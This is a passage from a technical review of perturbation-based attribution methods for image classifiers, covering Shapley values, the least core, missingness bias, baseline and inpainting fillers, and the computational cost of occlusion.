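Occlusion does no better here. When one distractor is hidden, the other still blocks the bonus, so the score falls from 50 to 45 and each distractor gets 5. This is the backup problem again, except that the regions now back each other up in lowering the score. Hiding both gives the pair −50. If the two distractors are treated as a single region from the start, its Shapley value is also negative, at −2. Occlusion therefore identifies a distractor as harmful only if the hidden region contains all of it.

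### The least core

Nagarajan and colleagues favour the core, an alternative that doesn't use averaging. It is the set of attributions that add up to v(N) and give every coalition at least its own score, x(S) ≥ v(S). Here x(S) is the total attribution of the regions in S, and v(∅) is subtracted from every score so that the empty coalition scores zero. In the example, the four useful regions score 100 by themselves and the full image scores only 50. The useful regions should therefore get at least 100 in total, which would leave the distractors with at most −50.

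But the distractors score 10 by themselves, so they should get at least 10. No attribution can meet both demands. Michael Maschler, Bezalel Peleg and Lloyd Shapley himself proposed a way out in 1979, which is to let every coalition fall short by the same amount ε and make ε as small as possible:

minimise ε, subject to x(N) = v(N) and x(S) ≥ v(S) − ε for every coalition S.

This is a linear program, meaning the goal and constraints are linear in the unknowns. The attributions that achieve the smallest ε form the least core.

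For any region D, two of the constraints confine its attribution to a range:

v(D) − ε ≤ x(D) ≤ v(N) − v(N ∖ D) + ε.

The lower limit is the region's pure effect minus ε, and the upper limit is its full effect plus ε. In the example, the pair of distractors has a pure effect of 10 and a full effect of −50, so ε must be at least 30. The smallest possible ε is 30, so every attribution in the least core gives the pair −20, halfway between the two effects.

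The division of the −20 between the two distractors is less certain, because the least core usually contains many attributions. Kera and colleagues' solver happened to return 5 for one distractor and −25 for the other, though the two are interchangeable. A further rule, called a selector, has to pick one attribution. The minimum-norm rule picks the one with the smallest sum of squares. The nucleolus instead minimises the next-largest shortfall, then each smaller one in turn. The table compares these attributions with the Shapley values and the occlusion results, which follow directly from the scores.

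| Region | Occlusion | Shapley value | Least core, minimum norm | Least core, nucleolus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful, adds 6 | 6 | 7 | 17.5 | 13.5 |
| Useful, adds 8 | 8 | 9 | 17.5 | 15.5 |
| Useful, adds 12 | 12 | 13 | 17.5 | 19.5 |
| Useful, adds 14 | 14 | 15 | 17.5 | 21.5 |
| Distractor 1 | 5 | 3 | −10 | −10 |
| Distractor 2 | 5 | 3 | −10 | −10 |

Both rules expose the distractors, but the minimum-norm rule loses the differences between the useful regions.

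Nagarajan and colleagues prove that a distractor's semivalue can exceed its least-core attribution by a guaranteed margin, if its average contribution never rises as more of the image becomes visible. For the Shapley value of the whole region, the margin is

(Shapley value) − (full effect) − ε.

The margin is positive only if the Shapley value lies above the midpoint of the pure and full effects, because ε is at least half the distance between them. If the contribution falls in a straight line as the context grows, the Shapley value is the midpoint and the theorem guarantees nothing. The theorem applies best to a region that stays helpful until the image is nearly complete, like the pair in the example. The researchers describe the decline in their photographs as nearly linear, though they plot it against the context's score rather than its size, so their measurements are more informative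 than the theorem.

### The marker, the fire and the flag

In the red-marker experiment, Nagarajan and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer to distinguish dogs, cats and birds. The training data had the marker on every dog picture, 30% of the cat pictures and no bird pictures. They divided marked cat pictures into 64 patches and measured how the marker changed the "cat" logit in 2,000 random contexts per picture.

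For each network, they kept 100 pictures in which the marker, on average, raised the logit in the lowest-scoring fifth of contexts and lowered it in the highest-scoring fifth. The average changes were +0.35 and −0.37 for the ResNet-50, and +0.92 and −1.33 for the transformer. They estimated Shapley values from 100 random reveal orders per picture and the least core from 6,400 sampled coalitions.

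They also looked for natural distractors in Salient ImageNet, where crowd workers have judged whether the features a network relies on belong to the main object. They took features that most workers placed outside the object and divided each photograph into 49 patches. They kept a region only if it raised the class logit on average in weak contexts and lowered it in strong ones (the top 30% by score). This left 354 regions for the ResNet-50 and 108 for the transformer. For comparison, they chose 200 other regions per network that affected the score without reversing sign.

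| Regions | Network | Mean Shapley value | Mean least-core attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker, per patch | ResNet-50 | 0.220 | 0.041 |
| Marker, per patch | Vision transformer | 0.419 | −0.221 |
| Natural distractors, whole region | ResNet-50 | 2.338 | 1.262 |
| Natural distractors, whole region | Vision transformer | 2.177 | 1.645 |
| Comparison regions, whole region | ResNet-50 | 0.614 | 0.838 |
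| Comparison regions, whole region | Vision transformer | 1.810 | 1.959 |

The Shapley value exceeded the least-core attribution for over 80% of the natural distractors but only 33% to 41% of the comparison regions, so the gap isn't just a general tendency of Shapley values to be larger.

In one photograph of a stove, adding the fire to a strong context of surrounding regions cut the "stove" logit from 9.00 to 7.80. The fire's Shapley value was 3.60 and its least-core attribution was 0.85, with more of the credit going to the stove's frame. In a photograph of a flagpole, adding the flag to a strong context cut the logit from 9.87 to 7.05. The flag's Shapley value was 3.76 and its least-core attribution was 1.77.

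In both photographs, the least-core attribution is smaller but still positive, as it is on average for the natural distractors. Someone who looked only at the least-core map would conclude that the fire supports "stove", though less strongly.

The marker experiment also shows that weighting a semivalue towards fuller images can, on average, bring the marker's credit close to what the least core gives it, without solving a linear program. Nagarajan and colleagues treated the marker as a single region and showed each of the other patches with probability p. As p rose from 0.2 to 0.8, the marker's semivalue minus its least-core attribution fell from 0.457 to −0.145 for the ResNet-50, and from 1.742 to −0.093 for the transformer.

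### How strong the evidence is

The study shows that sign reversal occurs, but not how often. Nagarajan and colleagues kept natural regions only if they showed a reversal, so the counts of 354 and 108 are not rates. They filtered the marked cat pictures in a similar way. They state that their results describe this selected group and not ImageNet in general.

The comparison regions can't supply the missing rate, because the researchers excluded any that reversed sign.

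The filter for natural regions also differs from the definition. A contextual distractor must lower the score of the complete image, but the filter used strong partial contexts. The stove's logit of 9.00 comes from such a context, so it doesn't measure the effect of covering the fire in the intact photograph, as occlusion would.

Sorting contexts by score may also exaggerate the reversal. A masked image can score unusually high partly because of which patches happen to be hidden, and revealing almost any other region may lower that score. The score would then tend to fall in the "strong" group even if the region were harmless. The test with different values of p is less prone to this problem because it varies how much of the picture is visible instead of sorting by score. It also shows the marker's effect declining, though in pictures that had already passed the filter.

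The least-core numbers are also limited because they were computed from a small sample of the constraints. A picture with 64 patches has about 18 billion billion coalitions, and each one adds a constraint. Nagarajan and colleagues sampled 6,400 coalitions by including each patch with probability one half, then added the empty and complete coalitions. Nearly all of the sampled images therefore showed about half the picture. But their proof relies on the constraint for the coalition that contains everything except the distractor, which random sampling would almost never produce.

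Kera and colleagues measured the effect of sampling in 60 artificial games with 10 or 14 players. The minimum-norm rule gave negative numbers to all the distractors when every constraint was in place, and to 88% of them with a tenth of the constraints. The exact Shapley value was negative for 64%, so averaging doesn't always hide a distractor. They write that the practical advantages of the least core over the Shapley value "remain incompletely understood".

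A developer who already suspects a region can more simply hide all of it in the intact photograph and see whether the class score rises. The least core may be more useful when nobody knows which regions to suspect, but its sampled version also needs more testing in that case.

### Whether partial views should count

Defenders of the Shapley value can reply that a region is real evidence if it helps in partial views. If a cook standing in front of the stove hides most of its frame, the fire may be what makes the stove recognisable. An attribution based only on the complete photograph would score the fire as harmful and fail to show this. Nagarajan and colleagues accept the point, and warn that semivalues may fail to show a region's positive contribution if they put too much weight on large contexts, or its harm if they put too much weight on small ones.

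The reply works better for the fire example than for the marker example. If the three classes have equal numbers of training pictures, only 23% of the marked pictures show cats, compared with a third of all pictures. The marker is therefore evidence against "cat" when nothing else is visible. It can still raise the "cat" logit if it raises the "dog" logit more, and the value function measures only the "cat" logit. The apparent support for "cat" in a weak context may therefore disappear if the score is a probability or the difference between the two logits. Weak contexts are also heavily masked, so part of the effect may come from the pixels used to fill the masked regions.

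A survey of regions that were not hand-picked would show how much the choice of weights matters in practice. Researchers could draw photographs at random, divide them by a fixed rule, and measure every region's average effect at several context sizes, including the full image. If the full effect and the Shapley value rarely differ in sign, most users can choose between them on other grounds. If they often differ, a heat map is hard to interpret without its weights. Which number is right for the fire would still depend on whether the reader is asking about this photograph or about stoves that are partly out of view.

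## What may stand in for the hidden pixels

Missingness bias, the classifier's reaction to the baseline itself, affects Shapley values more than occlusion because computing them hides more of the image. With 64 equal patches, occlusion hides one patch at a time, or 1.6% of the image. The Shapley value weights all coalition sizes equally, so its masked images are half hidden on average. LIME by default hides each superpixel with probability one half, so it is as exposed to the bias as the Shapley value.

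Heavy masking doesn't necessarily spoil an attribution, because a marginal contribution is a difference between two scores. Suppose the baseline lowers the class score by an amount b(m) that depends only on the number m of hidden patches, with b(0) = 0. Occlusion then adds b(1) to every patch's attribution, and the Shapley value adds b(64)/64, so the ranking of the patches stays the same in both cases. A bias that depends on which patches are hidden can change the ranking, for example when the remaining pieces and the black squares together resemble another object.

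### Mazes and crosswords

In 2022, Jain and colleagues measured the bias on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, each divided into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. When they blacked out a random half of the patches, a ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The network classified one photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. It seems to have classified the mask, since a picture full of black squares looks a little like a crossword.

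The labels changed quickly even when the researchers hid the least prominent patches first. Once a quarter of the image was black, the new labels were largely unrelated to the original ones, judged by distance in WordNet, a database that links words by meaning. In a Shapley calculation with 64 patches, about three quarters of the coalition sizes leave at least a quarter of the image hidden before the region being scored is added.

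The baseline colour also affected the attributions. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight baseline colours, made by setting red, green and blue each to zero or full strength, and compared the top-ranked regions for all 28 pairs of colours. For the ResNet-50, the maps agreed little more than random ones did.

Hiding a single object can also change what a network detects in the rest of the image. The researchers covered only the people in 21,634 photographs and checked whether the network still found the same other objects. Its list of other objects changed more than that of a vision transformer tested with no baseline in place of the hidden pixels. A developer who blacks out a dog's owner may therefore see the score change for reasons unrelated to the owner.

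Average and random colours gave similar results to black. Blurring reduced the bias, but the researchers could still roughly recognise completely blurred photographs. The bias also appeared with superpixels and larger patches, though it was weaker for very large ones, which slightly favours methods that hide big connected regions.

These experiments used networks trained with only random crops and flips. Some later training recipes paste rectangles from one picture into another, which probably makes a network less sensitive to square holes. But the problem hasn't gone away. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (Cohen, Chefer and Wolf, 2025) shows examples in which deleting, blurring or averaging randomly chosen pixels changes the predicted label, for both a ResNet and a vision transformer, even though most of the content remains visible.

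### Measuring the bias

Missingness bias is usually measured by comparing how often the classifier predicts each class on intact and on masked images. Let p_c be the share of intact images that receive label c, and q_c the share of masked images that do. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

bias = Σ_c q_c ln(q_c / p_c),

which is zero when the shares are equal. If a classifier labels half of the intact scans "tumour" and half "healthy", but calls 90% of the masked scans "healthy", the result is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37.

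The measure uses only class totals. If masking makes the classifier label ten dogs as cats and ten cats as dogs, the totals don't change and the measure misses all twenty errors. It also counts every shift in those totals as a distortion. When a mask covers a tumour, "healthy" is a reasonable label for the rest of the scan, so some of the 0.37 could be a correct response to lost evidence.

### Dropping tokens

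As a remedy, Jain and colleagues dropped the tokens of hidden patches. This is possible only in vision transformers, where the remaining tokens keep their positions and the later layers accept any number of tokens.

With the hidden patches' tokens dropped, ViT-S, a small vision transformer, kept a nearly even spread of predicted classes when half the image was missing. When its label did change, the new one was usually related to the old one. Blacking out patches also harmed the transformer less than the ResNet-50, so part of the advantage comes from the architecture, but dropping tokens worked better still. The transformer's LIME maps agreed perfectly across baseline colours only because dropping tokens involves no colour, so that agreement is not evidence of their accuracy.

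Jain and colleagues tested whether a transformer trained on 196 tokens is disrupted by receiving only 98, as a ResNet is by black squares. They trained another ViT-S with half of the tokens missing, and the two transformers responded to dropped tokens in much the same way. This suggests that the original didn't need special training to handle missing tokens.

The main drawback is that regions have to follow the patch grid. If a region covers only part of a patch, Jain and colleagues drop the whole token. When a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is divided into 64 regions of 28 by 28, some regions touch nine tokens of 16 by 16, so hiding such a region removes 2,304 pixels instead of 784. Neighbouring regions also share tokens, and a shared token is present only when both regions are visible. Its effect then looks like synergy between the regions, even if the classifier treats their contents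 separately.

Token dropping is still in use. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, remove one of 196 tokens at a time, which is single-region occlusion without a baseline. They divide the average effect of tokens outside the box around the object by the average effect of those inside. A ratio above 1 suggests that the transformer relies on the background, or on something like a watermark. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) does something similar for models that answer questions about pictures, by blocking attention to the hidden tokens.

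*Activation-Deactivation* (Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler, 2025) offers an equivalent for convolutional networks. Its program, ConvAD, sends a mask through the network alongside the image. After each convolution, it sets to zero the internal values that came entirely from hidden pixels. When nothing is hidden, the altered network gives exactly the same output as the original.

One experiment compared ConvAD with fixed baselines on three convolutional networks, using 150 images from each of three datasets. For each image, the search was for a smallest set of pixels that was enough for the network to give the original label. Those pixels were then pasted onto 100 plain backgrounds. In most cases, the sets found with ConvAD kept the label more often than those found with fixed baselines, and no single baseline value was best for every network and dataset.

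ConvAD needs access to the network's internals, and information leaks at the edge of a mask, where a filter covers both hidden and visible pixels. Its zeros are also a kind of baseline, applied inside the network rather than to the image. Since convolutional networks can use the zeros around an image's border to determine position, a block of zeros in the middle could conceivably mislead them.

### Retraining on masked images

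Another remedy is to train the classifier on masked images, so that the images it is tested on resemble its training data. Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2018 that researchers retrain a classifier with pixels removed before testing attributions on it. Jain and colleagues retrained their ResNet-50 with half of the patches blacked out in every picture. Masking then changed its predicted labels much less, and its LIME maps became clearly better than random ones at identifying the patches its predictions depended on.

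However, the retrained network is a different model. It may have learned to use parts of the image that the original ignored, especially since it was trained with half of the evidence missing. An attribution that is accurate for the retrained network might therefore be wrong for the original. Retraining also took about 20 hours on four graphics processors, and it is impossible for a model that a company offers only over the internet.

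### MCal

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, argue that most of this effort is unnecessary. They leave the classifier's weights alone and correct only its logits. Their method, MCal, works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on an intact image and record the predicted class.
2. Mask some patches at random, run the classifier again and record its logits z.
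3. Fit a matrix W and a vector b so that the corrected logits Wz + b give the highest possible probability, over many images, to the class recorded in step 1.
4. Repeat for each masking rate. When explaining an image, use the correction whose rate is closest to the share of the image that is hidden.

The brain-scan dataset has four classes (three kinds of tumour and "no tumour"), so each correction has only 20 numbers to fit, 16 in W and 4 in b. The fit takes seconds, and because the objective is convex, the program can't get stuck in an inferior solution. It is guaranteed to find the best linear correction for the training images, though a linear correction may not be enough. With 1,000 classes, W and b would contain about a million numbers and could overfit, so the researchers suggest using a simpler W.

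Sridhar and colleagues tested a vision transformer, ViT-B16, on brain scans, chest X-rays and microscope images of breast tissue, using black patches as the baseline. They also tested a language model on medical exam questions and decision-tree models on tables of patient data. Masking brain scans shifted the transformer's predictions towards "healthy", even when the researchers didn't mask the central patches, where a tumour was most likely to be. Loss of evidence for a tumour therefore can't easily explain the whole shift.

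MCal reduced the bias in all three kinds of data and often did better than retraining, though retraining did best on the brain scans, with a divergence of 0.00067. The separate corrections for each masking rate seem to matter, since a single correction for all rates usually did worse than retraining. Accuracy on intact images did not fall.

The evidence that MCal improves attributions is less direct. On the brain scans, the researchers kept only the patches that LIME or SHAP ranked highest and measured how much the model's confidence fell, which was less with the correction than without it. But they had fitted the correction to restore the original prediction on masked images, so confidence would probably fall less even if the ranking of patches were no better. A fairer test would use the same model to compare the rankings produced with and without the correction.

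Another concern is that the correction is trained to answer "tumour" even when a random mask covers the tumour. It can do so only by using whatever hints remain in the logits or by favouring "tumour" in general. An ideal correction would restore the label only when the tumour is visible.

### Does MCal still explain the original model?

If a single correction covers all masking rates and the score is a logit, the linearity axiom gives an exact answer. The corrected logit for class c is a weighted sum of the original logits plus the constant b_c. The constant cancels in every marginal contribution, which leaves

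corrected attribution of region i for class c = Σ_j W_cj · (original attribution of region i for class j).

This holds for occlusion as well as for Shapley values. The corrected "tumour" map is therefore a mixture of the original network's maps for every class. Suppose the corrected "tumour" logit is the original one minus half of the "healthy" logit. A region with attributions of 0.2 for "tumour" and −0.6 for "healthy" then gets 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. The region's effect on the original "tumour" logit is still 0.2, but the corrected map measures its effect on "tumour" relative to "healthy", which may well be a better thing to measure.

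The formula no longer holds when each masking rate has its own correction. Revealing a region can change the masking rate enough to switch to a different W and b, and part of the change in score then comes from that switch rather than from the region. The researchers' main bias figures come from the version with separate corrections, but their LIME and SHAP tests on brain scans used a single correction, so the two results support different versions of the method.

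Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge that MCal "fundamentally alters" the classifier, and they describe deploying the corrected version. The map then explains the model that makes a hospital's predictions, unless the hospital keeps using the original. In that case, the map explains a similar model that may give different scores even if it is equally accurate on intact scans. Users could at least print the maps from both models and treat the regions that differ as uncertain.

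### Three ways to fill the gap

A method that must fill in the hidden pixels can use a fixed baseline, marginal sampling (content from unrelated images) or conditional sampling (content that plausibly goes with the visible part). Marginal sampling gives the interventional value function, so called because it intervenes on the hidden pixels, setting them independently of the visible ones. Conditional sampling gives the conditional value function, also called observational.

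KernelSHAP was meant to estimate the conditional version. But it assumes that features are independent and takes the values of the hidden ones from random training examples, so in practice it computes the interventional version (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019, *Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent*).

An example with two pixels shows the difference. Suppose pixels A and B are always equal in the data, both 0 in half of the images and both 1 in the rest. The model uses only A, and its score is the value of A. Both pixels are 1 in the image being explained.

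| What replaces hidden pixels | v(∅) | v(A) | v(B) | v(AB) | Occlusion (A, B) | Shapley value (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Fixed, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Unrelated images | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 0 |
| Plausible content | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 |

Suppose a model reads pixel A but not pixel B, and each pixel's value determines the other's. Conditional Shapley values credit both pixels equally. When only B is visible, a plausible filling must set A to 1, so revealing B raises the score as much as revealing A does. With the same filling, occlusion gives both pixels zero, because the visible pixel is enough to restore the hidden one. Filling hidden pixels from unrelated images credits only A. A fixed baseline does too, unless it matches the image, in which case neither pixel gets credit.

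A second model that reads only B would make the same prediction as the first for every real image. Its conditional attributions would also be the same, but its interventional ones would be swapped. If the camera's sensor failed at B, only the second model would be affected, and only the interventional attributions could have been used to identify it beforehand.

The drawback of the interventional version is that it runs the model on inputs that can't occur. Half of its composites with one hidden pixel have a 0 next to a 1. The training data contain no such pairs, so the model wasn't trained to respond sensibly to them.

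### The dispute over dependent features

Aas and colleagues prefer conditional Shapley values. They warn that treating dependent features as independent can make explanations "very wrong", even for a simple linear model. But they assume that the conditional values are correct, which is the point in dispute. Sundararajan and Najmi object to using conditional values because they credit features that the model doesn't use.

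*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the right version of the Shapley value depends on the application. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what would change the bank's decision, so an explanation should be true to the bank's model. The researchers trained a linear model to predict loan defaults, then set each applicant's features to their averages in order of attribution. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking. This was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's interventional Shapley value is exactly how much the output falls when that feature is set to its average.

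Their other example is a search for genes that influence how a cancer responds to drugs. They used real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. The model tended to rely on one gene from a correlated group and make little use of the rest. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 because it also credited genes that the model didn't use. A biologist who is more interested in the disease than in the model would prefer that ranking.

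More recent papers still disagree. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that TreeSHAP, a widely used program for tree-based models, now defaults to the interventional version, but the paper prefers the conditional version for learning which features carry information about the prediction. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) defends the interventional version against the charge that it relies on unnatural inputs. It argues that the model's behaviour on such inputs is part of what the method is meant to measure, and so isn't a measurement error.

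That defence rebuts the charge of inaccuracy but not the charge of irrelevance. Even if an interventional value function perfectly recorded how a ResNet responds to a picture of a flatworm masked like a crossword, a developer would learn little from it about why the network recognised the flatworm in the original picture.

For images, the aim of isolating what the model relies on conflicts with the aim of keeping its inputs realistic. Suppose we want to know whether a classifier relies on snow. Filling the hidden pixels based on the visible ones could confuse the answer, since a visible husky makes snow more likely. But filling them from unrelated photographs produces composites unlike the training data, and missingness bias may then distort the result. Dropping tokens is attractive partly because it avoids both problems, at least for transformers.

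As a compromise, Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, suggest keeping a simple baseline but giving unnatural images less influence. They score each masked image from 0 (completely grey) to 1 (as similar to the training data as the original image) and multiply the class probability by this score. In a method such as RISE, which averages over masked images, heavily masked images then count for less. A change in the map may therefore come from judging pixels with more of the image visible, as well as from less bias.

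### Filling gaps with generated content

Inpainting programs, which fill a gap in a picture so that it looks natural, are a practical way to approximate the conditional version. Ideally, the result is a believable photograph without the object. *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) builds such a program into LIME and calls the result LILI. In one photograph of a sticking plaster, LILI ranked the plaster first, while LIME failed to do so with any of eight simple colour fillings. A filling can fail because its colour is close to the original or because the outline of the hole reveals the object.

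A good inpainter can also restore the object that was hidden. In a photograph of rose hips, the superpixels left thin traces of the fruit around the edge of the mask, and the program used them to paint the rose hips back in. Widening the mask by 8 pixels removed the fruit, and the classifier's confidence dropped sharply. Shadows can have the same effect, according to *Aligned Stable Inpainting* (2026), because a program may recreate an object to account for its remaining shadow. However, widening the masks makes those of neighbouring regions overlap, as regions that share a token do.

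Lindl and colleagues measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the features a network extracts from real and altered images. LILI scored 6.7, LIME's average colours 30.5, and an earlier inpainting method 56.5, where lower means more realistic. But a program that perfectly restored every hidden object would get the best score, so a low distance can't show that a filling hides the object.

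Their other test is more informative because it uses no filled pixels. They cropped each photograph to the smallest rectangle around the top-ranked regions and measured how well the classifier recognised the crop, with a bonus for small crops. On 100 photographs, LILI averaged −1.82 and LIME −1.63, where lower is better. This difference is small compared with the variation between photographs. LILI's rankings were also slightly less stable from run to run, and each map took about 12 seconds, compared with 4 for LIME.

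LILI uses a fairly small inpainting network because its developers judged diffusion models too slow. Diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise in many steps, usually give more convincing results. Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, cite a figure of five days on one graphics processor to produce 50,000 images. At that speed, the 1,000 masked images that LIME typically needs for one photograph would take about 2.4 hours.

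These researchers therefore removed whole animals instead of many combinations of regions. They used Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, to replace seals in drone photographs with ice or water, after which a program trained to detect seals no longer found any in 36 of 44 photographs. They conclude that the detector relies on the seals' shape, but removing a seal also removes its colour, texture and shadow. Their reverse test is better evidence that the surroundings matter little. They pasted the seals from the 44 photographs into 15 new backgrounds each, and the detector missed them in only 42 of 660 pictures.

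When the researchers asked the generator to replace the seals with boats, only 20 of the 44 results looked like boats, and the detector still reported seals in half of those. In one case, the detector reported nothing for one replacement but gave a confidence of 0.45 for another that looked similar. The researchers also warn that results depend on the generator's settings and its random starting point. An attribution from a single filling could therefore partly reflect chance, and averaging over several would multiply the computation required.

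Cohen and colleagues use Stable Diffusion to test attribution maps, not to make them. They repaint the highest-ranked patches as the classifier's second-choice class and check whether the label changes to that class. They use patches because the program handled scattered single pixels poorly. They never hide more than half of the picture, because beyond that point the program often adds a new object. About half of the images in a Shapley calculation have more than that hidden. A program that repaints without a target class may work better, but it would still have to generate most of the scene.

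None of these three projects uses a diffusion model to compute Shapley values for an image classifier. Lindl and colleagues mention a Shapley method that uses one, but it fills in missing entries in tables.

Generated content may also receive attribution. *Fragment-Aware Vision Transformers for Fresco-Fragment Style Classification* (2026) compares ways of preparing images of fresco fragments. When an inpainting program filled in the area around a fragment, that area received about three times as much attribution as in the other versions. The fragment still received most of the attribution, but the classifier was also using the generated content.

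### What would settle the choice

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, set two requirements for a filling. It should remove the information in the region, and the result should still resemble the images that the model knows. They found that none of the existing baselines they tested met both requirements, and that inpainting didn't solve the problem either. If a husky's snowy background is hidden, for example, a good inpainter will paint more snow, and a classifier that relies on snow will hardly react. (They also found that the choice of baseline changes which attribution method wins in benchmarks.)

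One proposal is to generate a baseline image for each model that produces zeros in the network's last layer before the logits. The information a baseline removes is measured by how far the logits shrink. Zeros in that layer leave almost nothing to produce a logit, so this baseline is bound to score well on that measure. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the baseline would also give better attributions.

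Independent evidence could come from classifiers whose behaviour is known in advance. Researchers could add two markers that always occur together to a set of photographs, and build a classifier that can read only one of them, as in the two-pixel example. A filling that leads to credit for the unread marker would be unsuitable for debugging. Repeating the test with more and more patches hidden would show how much each filling's errors grow.

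Another useful check is to repeat an analysis with a different filler. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) studied 19 models that describe pictures, using a diffusion-based program to remove objects from scenes. The researchers then remade every altered picture with a different kind of inpainting program and repeated the whole evaluation. The models' main tendencies remained, such as giving more weight than people do to an object's size and central position. Disagreement would show that a finding depends on the filler, but agreement doesn't prove that either filler is right, since both might repaint the snow.

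The most direct test would use pairs of real photographs taken from the same spot, one with an object and one without it. Researchers could hide the object in the first photograph with each filling and compare the classifier's score with its score for the second photograph, which is the true value without the object. This would help them decide how to hide whole objects, such as a dog's owner or a seal. It can't provide true values for most of the coalitions in a Shapley calculation, because no camera can photograph a scene with a random half of its patches missing.

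## How many model evaluations each approach needs

Each masked image requires one forward pass, or ten if the method averages over ten fillings, so the number of masked images determines which attributions are practical to compute. The table gives this number for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, assuming one filling per masked image and 1,000 forward passes per second.

| What the scheme hides or shows | Forward passes | Time |
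|---|---|---|
| Each of 196 separate patches of 16 by 16 pixels | 196 | 0.2 seconds |
| The same patch at every position, stride 1 | 43,681 | 44 seconds |
| Every single pixel | 50,176 | 50 seconds |
| Every rectangle | 635 million | 7 days |
| Every pair of pixels | 1.26 billion | 15 days |
| Every coalition of 64 patches | 2^64, or 18 billion billion | 585 million years |

In a 224 × 224 image, a 16 × 16 patch can start in any of 224 − 16 + 1 = 209 columns and 209 rows, which gives 43,681 positions. A rectangle of any size is defined by its first and last column (25,200 possible pairs) and its first and last row (another 25,200), which gives about 635 million rectangles. The schemes that hide parts of the image also need one model evaluation for the intact image.

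Actual speeds vary with the network and the hardware. *Incremental and Approximate Inference for Faster Occlusion-based Deep CNN Explanations* (Nakandala, Kumar and Papakonstantinou, 2019) cites an occlusion analysis of one image that needed 500,000 passes and took an hour on a graphics processor, or about 140 passes a second. At that speed, the computation listed at 44 seconds in the table would take about five minutes.

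Searching every position is therefore easy. Searching every rectangle is possible for a single important image, but would take 20 years for 1,000 images. If the rectangles must consist of whole 16-pixel patches, there are only 11,025 of them, and the search takes 11 seconds. Testing all 19,110 pairs of patches takes 19 seconds.

Each additional region doubles the number of model evaluations in an exhaustive search over coalitions. A 4 by 4 grid has 65,536 coalitions and takes about a minute. A 5 by 5 grid takes nine hours, and a 6 by 6 grid takes more than two years. A computer 1,000 times faster could handle only about ten more regions in the same time. These times are consistent with the limit of 20 to 25 features that *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values Approximation* (Ancona, Öztireli and Gross, 2019) gives for exact Shapley values.

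Restricting the search to connected regions still leaves too many to evaluate. In an 8 by 8 grid of patches, rows 2, 5 and 8 form a connected region when joined by the first-column patches between them. Each of the 36 remaining patches touches one of these rows, so adding any selection of them keeps the region connected. That gives at least 2^36 connected regions, which would take two years to evaluate, and the true number is far higher. Methods that attribute to connected regions are feasible because they fix a short list or a tree of regions beforehand.

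### Recomputing only what changed

Ordinary occlusion reruns the whole network for each position of the patch, even though a 16 by 16 patch leaves 99.5% of the photograph's pixels unchanged. Krypton, a program by Nakandala and colleagues, avoids most of this repetition in convolutional networks. It runs the intact image once and stores the output of every layer. For each patch position, it then recomputes only the values that the patch can affect and reuses the rest.

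The affected area grows from layer to layer. If a square of width W changes in a layer's input, and the layer's filters are K wide and move S steps at a time, the changed square in the output has a width of

(W + K − 1) / S, rounded up,

unless it already fills the layer. In VGG16, whose filters are 3 wide, a 16-pixel patch changes a square 18 wide out of 224 in the first layer. After two of the network's pooling steps, which halve the resolution, the square is 8 wide out of 56. After four it is 8 wide out of 14, and by the last filter layer it covers everything. The early layers therefore save nearly all of their work and the last ones save little.

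Nakandala and colleagues measured the speedup with a 16-pixel patch and a stride of 4. The exact version of Krypton, which produces the same map as ordinary occlusion, was 5.4 times as fast for VGG16 on a CPU and 3.9 times as fast on a GPU. For ResNet18, where the changed area grows faster, it was 2.1 times as fast on the CPU and 1.6 times as fast on the GPU. For Inception3, a network with many parallel branches, it was 1.5 times as fast on the CPU but slower than ordinary occlusion on the GPU.

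Two approximations reduce the computation further. One stops the changed square from growing beyond a set fraction of the layer, because values near its edge usually depend only weakly on the patch. The other first moves the patch in large steps, then returns with small steps to the areas where the score fell most. Together they made occlusion up to 34.5 times as fast for VGG16 on eye scans, where the researchers expected the diseased area to be small and used small steps on only a tenth of each scan. On ImageNet photographs, the same network ran about 20 times as fast on the CPU and 11 times as fast on the GPU. The large steps can miss a small but important spot. Changing the step size also doesn't help detect redundant evidence, because covering part of it barely changes the score.

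Nakandala, Nagrecha and colleagues extended Krypton to any convolutional network written in the PyTorch library and to video from fixed cameras in *Incremental and Approximate Computations for Accelerating Deep CNN Inference* (2020).

The savings probably don't carry over to standard vision transformers. Each value in a convolutional layer depends on a small neighbourhood, whereas an attention layer computes each token's new value as a weighted average over all tokens. Hiding one patch therefore changes every token after the first attention layer. Nakandala and colleagues say that layers with this kind of global context offer little opportunity for reuse. In the networks they studied, such layers came at the end and needed almost no computation, but a transformer has them throughout. Swin, which restricts attention to local windows, should save more than a standard vision transformer but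 less than a convolutional network.

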